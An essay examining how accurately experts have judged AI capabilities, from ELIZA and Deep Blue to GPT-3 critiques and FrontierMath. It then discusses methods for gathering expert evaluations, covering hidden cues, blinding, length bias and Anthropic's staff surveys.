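Alexander (2026) raises a similar question about AI forecasters in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. They now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary forecasting questions, but we don't yet know how far that success extends to other kinds of question.

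A record of good forecasts is therefore a reason to trust someone's estimate of how often a model will succeed, but a weak reason to trust their opinion of a particular answer. A laboratory with both a superforecaster and a physicist could test them by asking each for the model's overall success rate on fifty of the laboratory's own problems, and then for the chance that each answer is correct. If the superforecaster gives the more accurate overall rate and the physicist is better at telling right answers from wrong ones, the laboratory can use the superforecaster's rate to correct the physicist's calibration.

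## Expert verdicts on machines and how they turned out

In forecasting tournaments, everyone answers the same questions, with deadlines fixed in advance. Most famous verdicts on machines came instead from someone who tried a system, or thought about it for a long time, and then said publicly what it could or couldn't do. To check such a verdict, we need to know what the person claimed, on what evidence, whether the claim covered one system or every system of its kind, and what happened afterwards.

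### ELIZA and LaMDA

In 1966, Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT published ELIZA, a chatbot whose best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. It matched patterns in what people typed and reused their words in its replies. If someone typed "I am unhappy", it matched "I am" and replied "How long have you been unhappy?" It would have done the same with a made-up word in place of "unhappy". In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary had watched him work on the program for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Some psychiatrists hoped that a program of this kind could one day treat several hundred patients an hour.

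Weizenbaum was alarmed by how readily people treated ELIZA as if it understood, although wanting privacy doesn't quite mean believing that a program understands. They were judging one system from a short conversation, and they were wrong. ELIZA contained nothing that represented families or unhappiness, and a simple test could expose its lack of understanding. Alexander (2022), in *My Bet*, points out that if someone typed "Hello" in the middle of an hour-long conversation, ELIZA would greet them as if they had just arrived.

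In June 2022, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine told the Washington Post that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. His main evidence was a series of conversations with it, some of which he published in edited form. In one, he told LaMDA he assumed it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked whether that was true. LaMDA said it was. When a Post reporter asked LaMDA whether it considered itself a person, it said no. Lemoine said this was because the reporter had treated it like a robot. But if LaMDA's answers depended on what the questioner seemed to expect, neither answer is much evidence of whether it was sentient.

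Google rejected Lemoine's claim and fired him. *How AI's critics end up serving the AIs* records the opposite verdict on the same system from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who called it a "spread-sheet for words". Lemoine's claim was certainly poorly supported, and people often list it among the famous mistakes about AI, but it concerned consciousness, so nothing that has happened since could show whether it was true.

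### Chess and hand-written rules

In 1957, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who was skeptical, noted in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) that a ten-year-old beginner had beaten one of the best-known programs and that no program could yet play even amateur chess. This was roughly true at the time, but in 1967 an MIT program called Mac Hack beat Dreyfus himself. He protested that he had only been describing the programs that existed when he wrote.

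Dreyfus also developed a more general argument in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He said that good players see at once which part of the board matters, whereas a program that works through the alternatives will soon have too many to consider. With about 35 legal moves in a typical position, three moves by each side give 35⁶, or about 1.8 billion, sequences. But Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second and could skip many hopeless lines. Dreyfus was right about how people play, and his description fits the later research on the patterns chess masters remember, but he wrongly thought that a machine would have to play the same way.

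Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, made a similar mistake in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). He speculated that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might turn down a game because it would rather talk about poetry. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, but it could only play chess. Strong chess players were no better at predicting what computers would do. The mathematician Richard Borcherds told Epoch AI that several of them had assured him, 20 or 30 years earlier, that computers would never understand certain things about chess.

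Dreyfus did much better on rule-based AI, the attempt to make machines intelligent by giving them explicit facts and rules. He argued that everyday know-how depends on a background of skills and habits that nobody can write down completely. Companies sold many rule-based "expert systems" in the 1980s, but these were hard to maintain and tended to fail outside their narrow subjects. In the Cyc project, which started in 1984, researchers spent decades writing down common sense as statements for a computer, but they didn't produce a machine that could discuss ordinary life. The systems that can now do this learned from examples. Dreyfus's criticism of the whole approach has held up for half a century, though he made it when only the earliest rule-based systems existed.

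He was less successful with neural networks, the approach that replaced it. In the 1992 edition of his book, he argued that a neural network would need something like a human body and human needs to generalise as people do. Language models have neither, yet they generalise across a huge range of subjects. Their unusual pattern of mistakes may mean he was partly right that a network without them would not generalise as people do.

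### Hofstadter's questions for GPT-3

In *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, published in The Economist in June 2022, Hofstadter described testing GPT-3, then OpenAI's best-known language model. He and his colleague David Bender had asked it absurd questions. They asked when the Golden Gate Bridge had been transported across Egypt for the second time, and GPT-3 answered October 2016. It also answered that the Andromeda galaxy would break into an infinite number of parts if someone dropped a grain of salt on it.

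Hofstadter called these answers "cluelessly clueless", because GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea what it was talking about. He concluded that there were "no concepts" behind them, only a vast amount of absorbed text. He thought people missed this because they usually asked questions whose answers were already in print. He allowed that a network with senses and a body might eventually form flexible concepts. But he thought machine consciousness was at least decades away, and asked readers not to hold him to that estimate.

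One objection is that nobody had told GPT-3 it could refuse a question. GPT-3 continued whatever text it received, and in a list of questions and answers, a question is normally followed by an answer. Once it had answered one absurd question seriously, that exchange became an example in the text it was continuing.

People had already experimented with this. *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* describes how Nick Cammarata of OpenAI got GPT-3 to flag nonsense questions by adding an introduction that said the AI would answer normal questions and respond to nonsense with "yo be real". It concludes that a prompt can prove that GPT-3 knows how to do something but can't prove that it doesn't, since a slightly different prompt might work much better.

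Soon after Hofstadter's article appeared, a LessWrong post reported that GPT-3, given a similar instruction, rejected his questions and still answered sensible ones. Davis (2022), a computer scientist at New York University, suspected that GPT-3 was only separating ordinary questions from unusual ones. He changed the instructions so that it could answer, say "I don't know", or say "yo be real", and gave it three examples.

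The results partly confirmed his suspicion. GPT-3 responded "yo be real" to the odd but meaningful question of whether there are any Dutch landscape paintings within a mile of a hot dog stand. It also responded that it didn't know whether someone could put a tomato on top of their driving licence, or whether Homer had quoted the Gettysburg Address. When it did answer, it was right five times and wrong twice. Davis concluded that it did better than chance but was not reliable, and noted that the sample was very small.

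The instruction also made the task easier. If one question in 10,000 is nonsense, being 80% sure that a particular question is nonsense requires evidence about 40,000 times as likely to appear in a nonsense question as in a sensible one. If a third of the questions are nonsense, evidence eight times as likely is enough. A crude clue, such as a president and a prime number in the same sentence, might then be sufficient. So the LessWrong experiment showed that GPT-3 could use some difference between sense and nonsense, but not that it understood either well.

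Hofstadter's questions showed that GPT-3, without special instructions, would invent an answer to an absurd question and give no sign that anything was wrong, so its fluency was not evidence that an answer was true. But they didn't show that it had no concepts. It might have had some relevant knowledge that it wasn't using, and changing the prompt was an easy way to check. Nine examples chosen by the people asking the questions also couldn't show how often it failed.

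When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022, users tried Hofstadter's questions on it and found that it handled them without any instruction about nonsense. In 2026, however, leading models still made some of their mistakes on *Humanity's First Exam* by accepting a false premise.

Hofstadter changed his mind about the approach within about a year. In a podcast interview published in June 2023, he said that some of his core beliefs were collapsing, that AI might soon be far more intelligent than people, and that he found this terrifying. He had never expected deep thinking to come out of a network whose signals travel in only one direction. He still thought GPT-4 made too many mistakes to count as more intelligent than people. He changed his mind because of general progress in games, translation and writing, rather than a new analysis of his questions, so his new view is another expert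 verdict and doesn't itself prove that GPT-3 had concepts.

### Marcus's examples and Alexander's retests

Marcus had been collecting similar failures for longer. In January 2020, he gave GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, the beginnings of everyday stories to complete. In a story where two trophies were on a table and another was added, GPT-2 gave the total as five. It also wrote that a person who grew up in Hamburg spoke fluent English, and that a broken water bottle left behind some drops of beer. Marcus judged GPT-2's knowledge "superficial and unreliable", and argued that it was time to consider investing in approaches other than training networks on ever more text.

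Marcus and Davis published a similar critique of GPT-3 that August. In one of their stories, a thirsty person with a bad cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to some cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead."

Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, tried these prompts on a newer version of GPT-3 in June 2022. It got between five and seven right out of nine that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strictly he marked them. He gave it 4.5 out of six on prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed. He concluded that Marcus might still be right that these models lacked some essential kind of intelligence, but that none of the examples was evidence of it, because each weakness disappeared in the next model or the one after.

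One worry was that OpenAI had simply corrected the published examples, and other people suspected this too. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) discusses the economist Gary Smith, who had asked the model whether it was safe to walk downstairs backwards with his eyes closed and been told there was nothing to worry about. To check for this, Alexander tried a similar new example alongside each of Marcus's and reported no sign of cheating.

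In his reply, *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus accepted that the models had improved. But he said the question was whether the same kinds of failure would recur, not whether models would still fail on particular strings of words. He also reported Davis's objection that Alexander had retested only the prompts the older models had got wrong, and so couldn't have noticed if the newer model had become worse at others.

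The problem can be serious when a model's answers vary by chance. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of getting each of 20 questions right. It will fail about ten. If someone then gives the same model those ten again, it will get about five right and seem to have improved. Davis ran the full set of questions from the 2020 article and found a much more modest improvement, with fewer wild answers but also some new mistakes.

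Alexander had also reworded some of the prompts that still failed. The newer GPT-3 made a mistake when continuing a story about keys left in a pub, but it answered correctly when he asked directly where the keys were. As with Hofstadter's questions, this showed that the model could solve the problem when someone made the task clear, but it did not show that the model would do so reliably.

Marcus offered to bet that, within a day of getting full access to GPT-4, he and Davis would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander declined the bet because he expected them to find such failures. Since both sides expected GPT-4 to fail in these ways, its failures couldn't show which of them was right. A better test would have been how quickly the failures became rarer, and whether the improvement came from scale alone. In his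 next reply, *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus answered the title question with "Probably so."

That question is still hard to settle, because the method changed along with the size of the models. Today's systems still use large networks trained on text, but companies also train them to reason at length and let them run programs. Marcus can therefore say that more text was not enough, while Alexander can say that the basic approach kept working. It was clearly wrong to infer from GPT-2's failure to add two trophies and one that its successors would have similar trouble. Mistakes like those in Marcus's examples still happen but are now much harder to find.

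### The bet on pictures

In 2022, image generators often drew the right objects in the wrong arrangement, such as putting lipstick on an astronaut when the prompt asked for it on a fox. Vitor, one of Alexander's readers, thought this happened because they lacked an internal model of the world, and that fixing it would take something close to full artificial intelligence. Alexander bet Vitor $100 that image generators would solve the problem by June 2025.

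Alexander and his opponent chose five prompts. One described a library scene in the style of stained glass, in which a woman has a raven perched on her shoulder and the bird is holding a key. The best generator would make ten pictures for each prompt, and Alexander would win if, for three of the five prompts, at least one picture was correct in every detail. *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (Alexander, 2025) reports the result.

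| Date | System | Prompts passed |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Best available | 0 |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 1 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3, by Alexander's own count |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 |

Alexander had already claimed victory in September 2022, in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. By his count, Imagen had passed three prompts. When readers objected, a professional team of image labellers passed only one, because the llama had no clear bell on its tail and the farmer's basketball was more orange than red. Alexander withdrew the claim. Vitor conceded in 2025, but complained that Alexander had announced and retracted results and slightly changed the terms without consulting him. In *Open Thread 390*, Alexander agreed that this was bad behaviour and apologised.

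The terms favored the machine. A generator that draws a scene correctly one time in five has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of getting it right at least once in ten attempts. So a win could have meant only occasional success, although Alexander says GPT-4o's winning pictures all came on the first try.

The result was also weak evidence for the claim in the title of his 2022 post that size would solve these errors, because GPT-4o differed from DALL-E 2 in more than size. DALL-E 2 started with random noise and gradually turned it into a picture, whereas OpenAI built GPT-4o's image generation into a model that also handles text, and it produces a picture piece by piece. The bet showed that Vitor was wrong about how soon the problem would be solved, but not whether scale was what solved it.

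In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus agreed that Alexander had won but denied that AI had mastered composition, the skill of building a whole correctly from its parts. The five prompts had been public for three years, so they could have ended up in the training data. GPT-4o failed four consecutive times when Marcus asked it for a row of five characters that included a one-armed person, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels.

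Alexander replied that GPT-4o also succeeded on new prompts of about the same difficulty, which answers the charge of memorisation fairly well. He added that his own post had already shown it failing on a harder prompt. He and Marcus therefore largely agreed that the model could reliably arrange a few objects but made mistakes when there were many. Marcus predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027, so his prediction can't be checked for another year.

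### Mathematicians on FrontierMath

When Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024, the best models solved less than 2% of its problems. Scientific American later said this result showed that the models "lacked the ability to reason". Timothy Gowers and Terence Tao, both winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, commented on some of the harder problems. Gowers said he had no idea how to solve the ones he had looked at. According to Epoch AI, Tao thought that, without a real expert in the field, the only way to solve them in the near term would be for someone like a graduate student to work with an AI and algebra software. In a widely quoted comment, he also expected the problems to resist AI for at least several years.

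The FrontierMath problems resisted AI systems for less than two years. OpenAI's o3 solved about a quarter of them within weeks. In early 2026, Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reported that GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 31% of Tier 4, a set of even harder problems added after Tao and Gowers gave their views. GPT-5.4 Pro then reached 38% on Tier 4 and 50% on the other tiers. After Epoch AI corrected the benchmark's faulty questions, Claude Fable 5 scored close to 90%. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 98% on Tier 4, and LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, which reproduces Epoch AI's data, lists GPT-6.1 Sol at 100%.

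The evidence suggests that leaked answers don't explain the FrontierMath scores of OpenAI's models, even though OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to many of the problems. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18% of the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could see and 50% of those that Epoch AI had kept back. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 25% and 55% for GPT-5.4 Pro. On the easier tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the problems OpenAI had seen, 52% against 42%, but that difference could easily be chance.

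The mathematicians were right that the problems were extremely hard for people. Tao's forecast was wrong about how quickly machines would improve, a separate question on which his knowledge of mathematics was much less helpful.

A longer-term forecast is still open. Around the same time, Tao told Epoch AI that AI was very unlikely to do mathematical research unassisted within three or four years, and Borcherds guessed that it would overtake people in about ten years. AI systems have since solved some famous open problems, which makes Tao's estimate look too slow, but solving some open problems is much easier than taking over most research. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five AI systems 68 of the open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with $300 of computing per problem and no human help. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the others solved none.

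### Present failures and permanent limits

| Verdict | Evidence | What it covered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELIZA's users: it understands me | A short conversation | One system | Wrong |
| Dreyfus: programs can't play amateur chess | Recorded games | Existing systems | Right, but overtaken in two years |
| Dreyfus: counting out moves won't produce great chess | How people play | An approach | Wrong |
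| Dreyfus: written rules won't capture common sense | Philosophy and early programs | An approach | Has held so far |
| Hofstadter: a champion chess program will be generally intelligent | How people think | All chess programs | Wrong |
| Marcus: GPT-2 is unreliable about everyday situations | Failed prompts | One system | Right, but overtaken |
| Marcus: more text and computing won't be enough | The same prompts | An approach | Disputed, because the method changed |
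| Hofstadter: GPT-3 doesn't notice absurd questions | Nine examples | One system | Right without special instructions |
| Hofstadter: GPT-3 has no concepts | The same examples | One system | Not established |
| Lemoine: LaMDA is sentient | Conversations | One system | Nobody can check |
| Vitor: composition needs something close to full AI | Failed pictures | An approach | Lost the bet |
| Tao: FrontierMath will resist AI for several years | Reading the problems | All AI systems | Wrong |

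In these cases, experts were mostly right when they reported that an existing system had failed at something, and mostly wrong when they claimed that an approach could never do something or would not do it for years. This doesn't mean that they showed better judgment about the present, because a report of a failure claims very little. GPT-2 did say that two trophies and one make five, and no later model can change that. But the claim that no such system will ever add correctly would be proved false by a single later model that did.

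People can be wrong even about machines that already exist. ELIZA's users misjudged the program while using it, perhaps because a mistake is easier to notice than a lack of understanding behind a sensible reply. Critics can also test an old or weaker model and present the result as the current limit of AI. The post *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* accuses Marcus of this, and notes that models trained to reason are much better at such tasks because they can check their work.

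Some claims about a whole approach do hold up. Dreyfus's argument about written rules held up well because it applied to any such system, however large, since someone would have to write down the background knowledge. His argument about chess also seemed to apply generally, but it depended on how many positions a computer could examine, and that number grew enormously. A list of a system's mistakes doesn't show whether the limit is permanent or whether more training, a different prompt or a new method will remove it.

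Hofstadter's verdict of "no concepts" was about an existing system, but it went far beyond the answers he had observed. Claims about a system's inner workings, like predictions about the future, need more supporting evidence the further they go beyond the observed answers.

When a prediction fails, people sometimes defend the claim behind it by changing what counts as intelligence. *How AI's critics end up serving the AIs* accuses critics of doing this repeatedly. This is sometimes reasonable. Hofstadter said in 1996 that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. His conclusion was sensible, since the machines that had changed his mind could do little except play chess. It is harder to argue this way about a system that succeeds at chess, mathematics, translation and programming, because if none of these requires thought, few tasks are left that do.

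### Why famous cases are a biased sample

These cases don't show how often experts are wrong, because people remember them for being striking. Suppose 100 experts each say that machines will never do a certain thing, and 20 of them turn out to be wrong within thirty years. If half of the wrong claims become famous but only 5% of the others do, ten of the famous claims will have failed and four will have held. Someone who knew only the famous cases would think that 71% of such claims fail, when the real figure is 20%.

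A single event can also disprove a claim that machines will never do something, but no event can prove it. Dreyfus was right about written rules, but no single event showed this as clearly as Kasparov's defeat showed other experts to be wrong, so people tell the story less often. Hofstadter, Marcus and Vitor all made their claims between 2020 and 2022, shortly before unusually rapid progress, so the failures of their broader claims are not three independent results.

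The evidence behind each verdict can be selected too. A critic may publish the nine funniest answers out of an unknown number, and a company may announce the one theorem its system proved. Adamczewski and Bloom quote Tao's complaint about AI mathematics that "Successes are announced and failures are not." Marcus and Davis did better than most. They had only about 150 examples from GPT-3, obtained through someone else's access, but they published all of them, so readers could see how often the model succeeded. The forecasting tournaments described earlier avoid much of this bias by recording every forecast before the outcome is known.

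## Collecting expert judgments of an AI system

Hofstadter, Marcus and Lemoine each chose their own questions, knew which system was answering, and decided afterwards what the answers showed. A laboratory that wants a more reliable verdict can change all three. The order of the steps matters because some mistakes cannot be undone. For example, once judges have heard each other's opinions, nobody can find out what they would have said alone.

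### Before anyone sees an answer

The first step is to choose judges by what they can check, not by how eminent they are. A specialist in magnetism can find a sign error in a calculation about magnets, but may be unable to check a chatbot's account of a laboratory procedure. The organiser can test what candidates can check by giving them ten answers, five of which contain planted errors. If a candidate misses most of the errors, their ratings reflect something other than whether the answers are correct.

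Next, the organiser writes down the claim and the results that would count against it. Otherwise, judges can explain away each failure. When they do, the claim has usually narrowed by the end, for example from "magnetism" to "standard problems in magnetism", without anyone remembering the change.

Someone who doubts the claim should write part of the list, because they may think of explanations that its supporters miss. Melanie Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* gives an example from research on babies. In a 2007 experiment, babies watched one puppet help a climber up a hill and another push it down, and nearly all of them then reached for the helper. The researchers carefully ruled out several rival explanations, such as a liking for upward motion, and concluded that babies prefer those who help. Five years later, another group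 that doubted this conclusion noticed that the climber had bounced at the top of the hill, but only in the scene with the helper. When it bounced in both scenes, the babies showed no preference. The first group disputed this result, but in 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

The organiser then draws tasks at random from a list of the work the claim covers, such as every calculation the laboratory finished in the past year. Judges who pick their own tasks tend to pick memorable ones, where the model did unusually well or badly. They can still add a few favourites, as long as the organiser scores these separately. If the model gets nine of ten favourites right but only 24 of 40 random tasks, the favourites were a poor guide to how well it does on the work as a whole.

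### Clever Hans and hidden cues

Clever Hans was a German horse who became famous in 1904 for doing arithmetic, telling the time and identifying composers, all by tapping a hoof. Sceptics suspected that his trainer was signalling the answers, but Hans could perform without him. A commission of experts examined Hans that year and found no trick.

The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found the explanation in 1907. Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when he couldn't see the questioner's face. He had learned to stop tapping when people's expressions changed slightly as he reached the right number. People didn't know they were making these changes, and Pfungst couldn't suppress his own even when he tried.

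Removing the trainer had ruled out deliberate signals from him, but the other questioners were giving the same signals by accident. Pfungst succeeded because he varied what the questioner knew as well as who asked the questions.

An expert who objects only to a chatbot's wrong answers is giving it the same sort of help that Hans got. The chatbot can't see the expert's face, but it can read the objections. Anthropic gives an example in its system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview, which it released to selected organisations in April 2026. The model reported that a training run had finished, and the user replied that this seemed wrong. The model corrected itself only after this objection, when it looked again and found that it had mistaken the target for the progress so far.

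To keep follow-up questions from hinting at the right answer, the organiser can fix them in advance and have someone who doesn't know the answers send them. If every answer gets the reply "Please check this", a model that simply backs down when questioned will change right answers too.

The judges should not know whether an answer came from the new model, its predecessor or a doctoral student. A judge who knows may see a gap in a derivation as a sensible shortcut if it came from a famous model, but as a mistake if it came from a student. An organiser can detect this bias by showing two groups of judges the same answer under different names and comparing their marks. Judges may still recognise a chatbot's style when the names are hidden, so they should guess the source of each answer after marking it. If they guess right 80% of the time when chance would give 50%, the organiser has failed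 to hide the source.

### Repeated prompts and human answers

Asking each question once can hide a large difference between models, one that would greatly change how a laboratory uses them. Suppose one model always solves 20 of 40 tasks and never solves the rest, while another has a 50% chance on every task. Both will score about 50% on a single try. With three tries per task, the first model's results agree on every task, while the second's agree on only about a quarter of them, since the chance of three successes or three failures is 2 × 0.5³ = 0.25.

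People should answer the same questions as the model under the same conditions, because otherwise a failure might reflect a problem with the question rather than the model. Mitchell describes an experiment in which o3 and two other reasoning models, all since replaced, tried to solve visual puzzles and state the rule behind each one. When their solutions were correct, they stated the intended rule only about 70% of the time. People stated it about 90% of the time, so the difficulty of putting the rules into words doesn't fully explain the models' result.

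### Judging alone, then discussing

If five judges are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. If the others instead go along with the first judge to speak, the group will be right only 70% of the time, although it looks unanimous. Ratings that cluster around the opinion of whoever spoke first or is most senior are a sign of this problem. Organisers can avoid it by having each judge submit written ratings before hearing anyone else's.

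Discussion is still useful after the first ratings, because some disagreements come from misreading. The organiser should keep the ratings from both before and after the discussion. If everyone moves towards the senior judge but nobody has pointed out an error, the earlier ratings are better evidence.

### Ratings, rubrics and choices between two answers

The organiser also has to decide what to ask the judges. There are three common formats.

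| Format | What the judge decides | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rating | How good the answer is, from 1 to 10 | Quick, and can reflect qualities nobody listed | One judge's 7 may be another's 5 |
| Rubric | Which points on a list the answer earns | Shows where an answer fell short | Leaves out whatever its author didn't think of |
| Choice between two | Which of two answers is better | Comparing is easier than scoring | Doesn't show whether either is good enough |

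In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared rubrics with choices between two answers. For each of 30 legal tasks, such as drafting a reply to a court filing, they had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers at three levels of quality. They told the model to be excellent, good or intermediate in six respects, including precision and depth of analysis. They therefore knew the intended order of the answers, which people judging understanding usually don't.

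The judges were 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. For each task, a lawyer either scored three versions against a rubric written by legal experts or chose the better version in each of the three possible pairs.

| | Rubric | Choice between two |
|---|---|---|
| Individual comparisons that favoured the better version (ties count half) | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Average rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling the lawyers | 0.15 | 0.91 |
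| Median time per evaluation | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

The correlation of 0.91 overstates how accurate the individual lawyers were. The study collected about 17 judgments for each pair of quality levels on each task. If 17 independent judges are each right 66.9% of the time, their majority is right about 93% of the time. The majority of three such judges is right only 74% of the time, so a small panel is unlikely to match the study's results.

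The rubrics may have done badly because they included many points on which the versions didn't differ. When Yang and colleagues compared versions of different quality on each point of a rubric, the scores were tied about three quarters of the time. A rubric that concentrated on the six ways the versions differed might have done much better.

### The effect of length and style

The better version was also the longer one in 99.3% of the pairs. Lawyers who always chose the longer answer would have been right nearly every time, which these lawyers were not, but length could still have influenced them. To test for this influence, Yang and colleagues kept the excellent versions and produced new versions of the weaker ones that were longer than the excellent ones. Twelve of the lawyers then judged 300 of these altered pairs. They chose the excellent version 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% in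 the original pairs.

Yang and colleagues estimate the effect of length by assuming that being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it. Let L be this effect and Q the effect of everything else, both in percentage points. Then:

50 + Q + L = 70.3

50 + Q − L = 43.7

This gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0, so length accounts for about two thirds of the excellent versions' original advantage. With length balanced, the lawyers would have chosen the excellent version 57% of the time, not much more than the rubrics' 54.2%. That comparison is rough because nobody scored the altered pairs with a rubric. The preference for length may be partly reasonable, since a longer legal memo can cover more. The new versions may also have improved in substance.

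Public votes on models have the same problem. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one. In August 2024, its operators estimated how length and formatting, such as headings and lists, affected the votes. Length had by far the largest effect. After they adjusted for both, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, two small models, fell in the ranking and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. These models are now obsolete, but the lawyers' results suggest that length still affects judgments of newer models, even by experts.

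Telling judges to ignore length is unlikely to be enough. It is safer to give the model and its human competitors the same word limit and plain format. The organiser can then check whether the longer answer in each pair still wins more often than its accuracy justifies.

Asking experts to choose between two answers best tests a claim about understanding when a competent person wrote one of them, because a model that always beats a weak rival may still be poor. A short rubric is also worth including because it shows what went wrong.

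### Delaying the overall verdict

In 2019, Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony proposed a method that uses intuition but delays it. The people making a decision first agree on a handful of separate aspects to assess. They rate each one on its own evidence, as independently as possible, and discuss an overall verdict only after completing all the ratings. That verdict can still be intuitive and doesn't have to equal the average of the ratings.

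The idea goes back to Kahneman's time in the Israeli army. After finding that interviews there predicted almost nothing, he designed a new one in which interviewers rated six traits one at a time, using factual questions. The interviewers complained that this turned them into robots, so he let them finish by closing their eyes and giving an overall rating. The sum of the six ratings predicted soldiers' performance much better than the old interviews had, and the closed-eyes rating did about as well. This suggests that the interviewers' intuition had been poor partly because they had used it too early.

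A physicist judging a derivation could separately rate the final result, the steps, and whether the answer includes the conditions under which its method stops working. Delaying the overall judgment until after these ratings is meant to limit the halo effect, in which a good impression on one point raises the marks on others. A physicist who has already decided that the model is brilliant will probably read a vague step charitably. Much of the evidence for this approach comes from interviewing people, so how much it helps in judging machines is uncertain.

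### Surveys of Anthropic's staff

Developers face these problems when they ask their own employees what a new model can do. Anthropic has included staff surveys in its system cards since at least May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The main question has been whether a model could replace an entry-level researcher at the company, because Anthropic's safety policy called for stronger precautions once a model could do so.

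By November 2025, Anthropic's automated tests could no longer rule out on their own that a model could completely automate a junior researcher. On one test, a score below 0.6 would have ruled this out, but Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.604. Anthropic also surveyed 18 technical staff, mostly from among the 30 heaviest internal users of its programming tool, Claude Code. They spent over two hours trying the model on their own work. Anthropic would conclude that the model lacked the ability if fewer than half of them thought it had it and their median estimate of the productivity boost was below threefold. Eight of the 18 could therefore have said yes without changing the conclusion.

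| Model | Staff | First answers about replacing an entry-level researcher | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18 | None thought it had crossed the threshold, though two called it a near-complete replacement, with caveats | None reported |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | Eleven thought it unlikely within three months, and five gave other answers | Messages to those five |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 18 | One thought it was already a replacement, and four gave it a 50% chance with three months of work on the surrounding tools | None |

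METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) makes the Opus 4.6 survey the best documented. Anthropic asked whether the model could become a drop-in replacement within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If sixteen people had each put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen that answer, and the result would have looked like a unanimous no.

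The wording may also have influenced the answers. Staff read at the start of the survey that it was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had crossed the threshold, and the key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR considers these problems minor, but they could bias the answers in the same direction.

Anthropic then followed up only with the five people whose answers implied more risk. It reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection, and that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. It saw no sign of strong pressure, though it had read only summaries of the exchanges. Following up with only these five is the same mistake as auditing only a model's failures,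 because some of the other eleven might also have misread the question.

The follow-up also makes the surveys hard to compare. The first answers hardly changed, but the published result rose from nobody for Opus 4.6 to five people for Mythos Preview. Before the follow-up, five people had also given other answers about Opus 4.6. Anthropic acknowledged that it expected the Mythos Preview numbers to fall after a similar conversation, but didn't hold one.

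The respondents' interests could bias their answers in opposite directions. Employees stand to gain if their company does well, which gives them a reason to rate the model's help generously. It also gives them a reason to set a high bar for "replacement", because a finding that the model had crossed a safety threshold could complicate its release. Either bias can affect even honest respondents, because a vague question leaves room for interpretation.

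People's expectations can also affect their judgments. When METR surveyed people about how much AI increased the value of their work, its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR (2026) suggests that the staff may have been thinking of earlier findings that people overestimate such gains.

The productivity figures for Mythos Preview show how a vague question can make answers hard to interpret. Anthropic reported an average gain of about fourfold compared with using no AI. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objected in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that the company hadn't published the question. A fourfold gain could mean that AI is as useful as having every employee work four times as fast at everything, which would be transforming the company. It could also mean that last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI.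 That would be a much smaller gain, because people may now do low-value tasks that they would otherwise have skipped. Redwood estimated the first kind of gain at about 1.55-fold, with low confidence.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a March 2026 poll in which 130 research staff answered a clearer question. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI model. But a larger sample doesn't correct a shared tendency to overestimate. When Anthropic checked early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself, it found that the contributions were real but either smaller than people had thought or different in kind.

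METR agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of this type, but it relied on outside evidence and said Anthropic's report didn't establish this. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review. METR recommends surveying more people, wording the questions neutrally, and letting respondents give any percentage. Redwood would prefer an outside organisation to run the surveys. Anthropic could also give each staff member either the new model or its predecessor for a week, without saying which, and see whether their estimates differ.

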